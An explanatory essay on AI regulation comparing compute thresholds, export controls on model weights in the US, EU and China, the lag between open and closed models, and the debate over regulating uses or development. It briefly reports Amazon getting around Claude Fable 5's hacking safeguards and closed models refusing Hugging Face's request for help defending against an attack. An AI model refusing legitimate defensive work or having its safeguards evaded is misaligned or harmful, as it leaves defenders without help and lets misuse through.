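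Lawmakers have also tried to use computation to decide which models to regulate. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

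Nobody can tell in advance whether a model will meet such a definition, so the order also set an interim threshold that developers could calculate. They had to report to the government if training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold also appears in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans, and in the Chinese proposals of October 2026.

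A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in training. Take two invented models:

- Model A has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. It needs 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Model B uses all of its 500 billion parameters for every token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. It needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

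A rule based on computation would cover only B, and a rule for models with at least 2 trillion parameters would cover only A, though neither computation nor parameter count measures how dangerous a model is.

As methods improve, models of a given capability can also fall below a fixed threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continues, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take a sixteenth as many in 32 months, or about 6 × 10²⁴. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would then cover many more developers.

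### An American rule that nobody enforces

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended export controls to model weights. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

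The rule never covered weights that anyone could download. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, it also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Every strong open release would therefore shrink the list of controlled models, and a Chinese laboratory's release could exempt American companies' closed models. The exemption was sensible, since requiring a licence for a closed model does little if a foreign buyer can download a better one.

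On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had told its staff not to enforce it. Pillsbury, another law firm, points out that the rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations because the department never took the formal steps to remove it, though many people, including ChinaTalk, have since described it as rescinded. GAO accepted that the rescission was only planned.

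The Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier (2026) found in a mid-year review that the old rule had not been formally rescinded but was not being enforced. So a company that exports closed weights still faces a formal requirement that officials have said they will not enforce.

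### A service switched off in one evening

The government has meanwhile used export law in a way that the 2025 rule did not provide for. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

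*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which were meant to keep the public from using its most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models. The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

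The order worked quickly because Anthropic ran both models itself, but it was a poor way to steer their effects. It distinguished users by nationality, which Anthropic apparently had no reason to check before, so an American hospital lost access along with any foreign hacker. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If companies do check, a future order could be narrower, although nationality is a poor guide to who intends harm.

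### Europe's duties begin when a model reaches the market

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for uses. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

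The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

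The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Even without these exemptions, someone who publishes only a method has no model to document, so the LoRA paper would have created no duties under the Act, however many models other people later altered with it.

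Most people who modify models are also exempt. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the original has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train. By the formula above, fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the threshold. The threshold spares thousands of hobbyists paperwork they couldn't manage, but it also exempts anyone who trains a LoRA file to imitate an actress.

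For those cases the EU relies on rules about uses. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several uses. One is collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database, as Clearview AI did. Another is inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and an employer can't avoid this ban by choosing another architecture. But the Act excludes military and national security uses, so it doesn't apply to the weapons that troubled Redmon.

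Rules on uses have also taken longer to put into practice. The Act's detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them, to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. A threshold for models needs only one number, whereas a hospital, a bank and a recruiter each need to know what a safe system looks like in their own field.

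### China's draft list comes closest to methods

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Those six include software that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection.

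The restricted technologies include the "core technology" of a large model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the global top ten on some measure. According to ChinaTalk, this core technology includes the source code, architecture design and techniques for faster training, as well as the weights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists methods for planning tasks, coordinating several agents, and keeping clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips running. None of the American or European rules described above covers as much of how people build models.

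China set a precedent in August 2020, when it restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations while the first Trump administration was forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) quotes a trade expert, Cui Fan, who said the rules would cover transfers within a single company. The control was fairly easy to enforce because one company held the algorithm and a sale of that size can't happen in secret.

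The 2026 draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. According to the ministry's explanation, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a first open-source release of restricted technology would count as an export but qualify for an automatic licence, so companies could proceed almost as soon as they had reported it. The treatment of a covered model therefore depends on how it leaves the country.

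| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers send requests through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Releases the weights as open source | Export, with an automatic licence available |
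| Delivers the weights to one foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| Supplies weights that are already public | Exempt |

A company would therefore need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one foreign hospital, but could get an automatic one to release them to everybody. This makes little sense as protection against misuse and more as industrial policy, since openness has attracted users worldwide to Chinese models, while a private sale gives an advantage to one buyer. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, although a technique for attacking power grids remains dangerous after a better one appears. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* similarly links the 2025 addition of battery technologies to China's confidence that it leads the world in them.

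The same announcement proposes stricter rules for biology. It would prohibit exporting techniques for genetically modifying dangerous microbes to give them new abilities. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) lists the exemption for published knowledge under AI only. So the Chinese government seems prepared to control some methods even after publication, though anyone abroad can still read a published paper.

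The thresholds are open to dispute. By ChinaTalk's count, only four Chinese models released by October had more than 2 trillion parameters, and a developer could deliberately stay just below that size. The top-ten condition is broader. The draft doesn't specify a ranking and allows measures such as training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives, so a fairly weak but popular model could qualify.

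Officials would also find some transfers much easier to detect than others. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. An acquisition leaves contracts and payments that officials can trace, while an engineer who takes a job abroad and explains how a training run worked may leave no record.

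Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the list as a proposal on 3 December, after the comment period had ended on 15 November. However, companies have already had to register since 16 October before exporting any of the listed technologies. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that, according to a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within the first week and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing. So far the registration rule mainly gives the ministry a record of what leaves the country. ChinaTalk thinks this is one of its purposes, since officials can use the record to decide what to license.

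### How long a secret method stays exclusive

Even without a law, companies can restrict a method by not publishing it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the architecture, size or training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, whose parent company had published the transformer, had begun delaying important papers on generative AI by six months. A company that keeps its method secret and sells only a service can refuse individual customers, as a chemical supplier can. But it chooses customers mostly for commercial reasons, and outside researchers can't check the method for flaws.

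The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long such an advantage lasts. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises measurements by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. For each leading open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on a fixed index. The gaps were mostly two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model from which Moonshot had removed security data, trailed by 64 days, and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

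Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for early 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on tests with public ones. Developers may train on material that resembles the public questions, so the longer figure could be more accurate.

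These are all gaps between models, which depend on chips, data and money as well as methods. Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem at length before it answers, is probably the best example of the gap for a single method. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model of this kind, on 12 September 2024. It outlined the idea but withheld the details and hid the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and an account of how it had trained them. Raschka measured the same gap for R1.

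OpenAI had the method to itself for longer than that, since it must have developed it well before September. But every competitor could learn from its announcement that the approach worked, which is often the most expensive thing to find out. A competitor can also catch up without learning the method, by training its own model on the closed model's answers. In July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

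A lead in methods can be expressed as an amount of computation. If progress halves the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a developer whose methods are four months behind needs 2^(4/8), or about 1.4, times as much. The eight-month figure is an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7. That is a small handicap for a rich competitor and a larger one for a company that can't buy enough chips. But the eight-month figure is an average, and a few rare advances are much larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the past gain to a few changes that help most at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer. If Google had kept the transformer secret, its lead might have lasted much longer than four months.

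Not everyone can run a model whose weights are published. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it has at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Controls on chips therefore still limit what people can do with open models, at least until smaller ones perform as well as the largest.

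### Regulating uses or regulating development

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argues that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. He argued this in 2024 when opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic misuse. An electric motor, he wrote, can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and a manufacturer held liable for all of them would stop making useful motors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a related argument that year in *AI safety is not a model property*. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish advertising from fraud, because the difference depends on who sends the email and why.

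*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues for regulating the development of models. It says that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, that users find ways around safeguards once a model is on the market, and that copies spread, so a law that applies only to uses comes too late. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern neural networks, supported SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied regardless of whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to development but mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

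Much of this dispute depends on which harm people have in mind. If a police force uses face recognition unlawfully, a court can identify the force and order it to stop and compensate the victims. Regulating uses works well there, without restricting the tumour scanner. But someone who causes a mass poisoning can't compensate the victims, and an anonymous forum user who makes sexual fakes may never appear in court, so lawmakers have turned to platforms and toolmakers as well. The case for regulating the few companies that train large models is stronger where users are harder to control. That doesn't show that regulating methods would work, since almost everyone on either side of the SB 1047 debate was arguing about models.

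Rules on models also hinder defenders. @IT reports that when hackers attacked Hugging Face, the company asked leading closed models for help and met built-in refusals. It then used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model without such limits. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by that weekend. Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or services that open models make more valuable, so the letter reflects their interests as well as their beliefs. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

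The most far-reaching proposal to regulate AI development in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced systems and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, so that the government could act before a superintelligence existed. In November the libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the list of traits would criminalize today's AI.

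If a ban on precursors lists specific traits, a developer can train a system that avoids them and is just as dangerous. If it lists general traits, it will also cover useful products, much as the skills needed for hacking are also those of a good programmer. A regulator can count the chips in a data centre before training starts, but can usually confirm a trait only by testing the finished model, by which time the developer has already broken the law.

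In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would cover a specific activity at a few companies, and inspectors could in principle monitor that activity. They would still have to decide where self-improvement begins, since programmers already use AI models to write and test the software that trains the next models.
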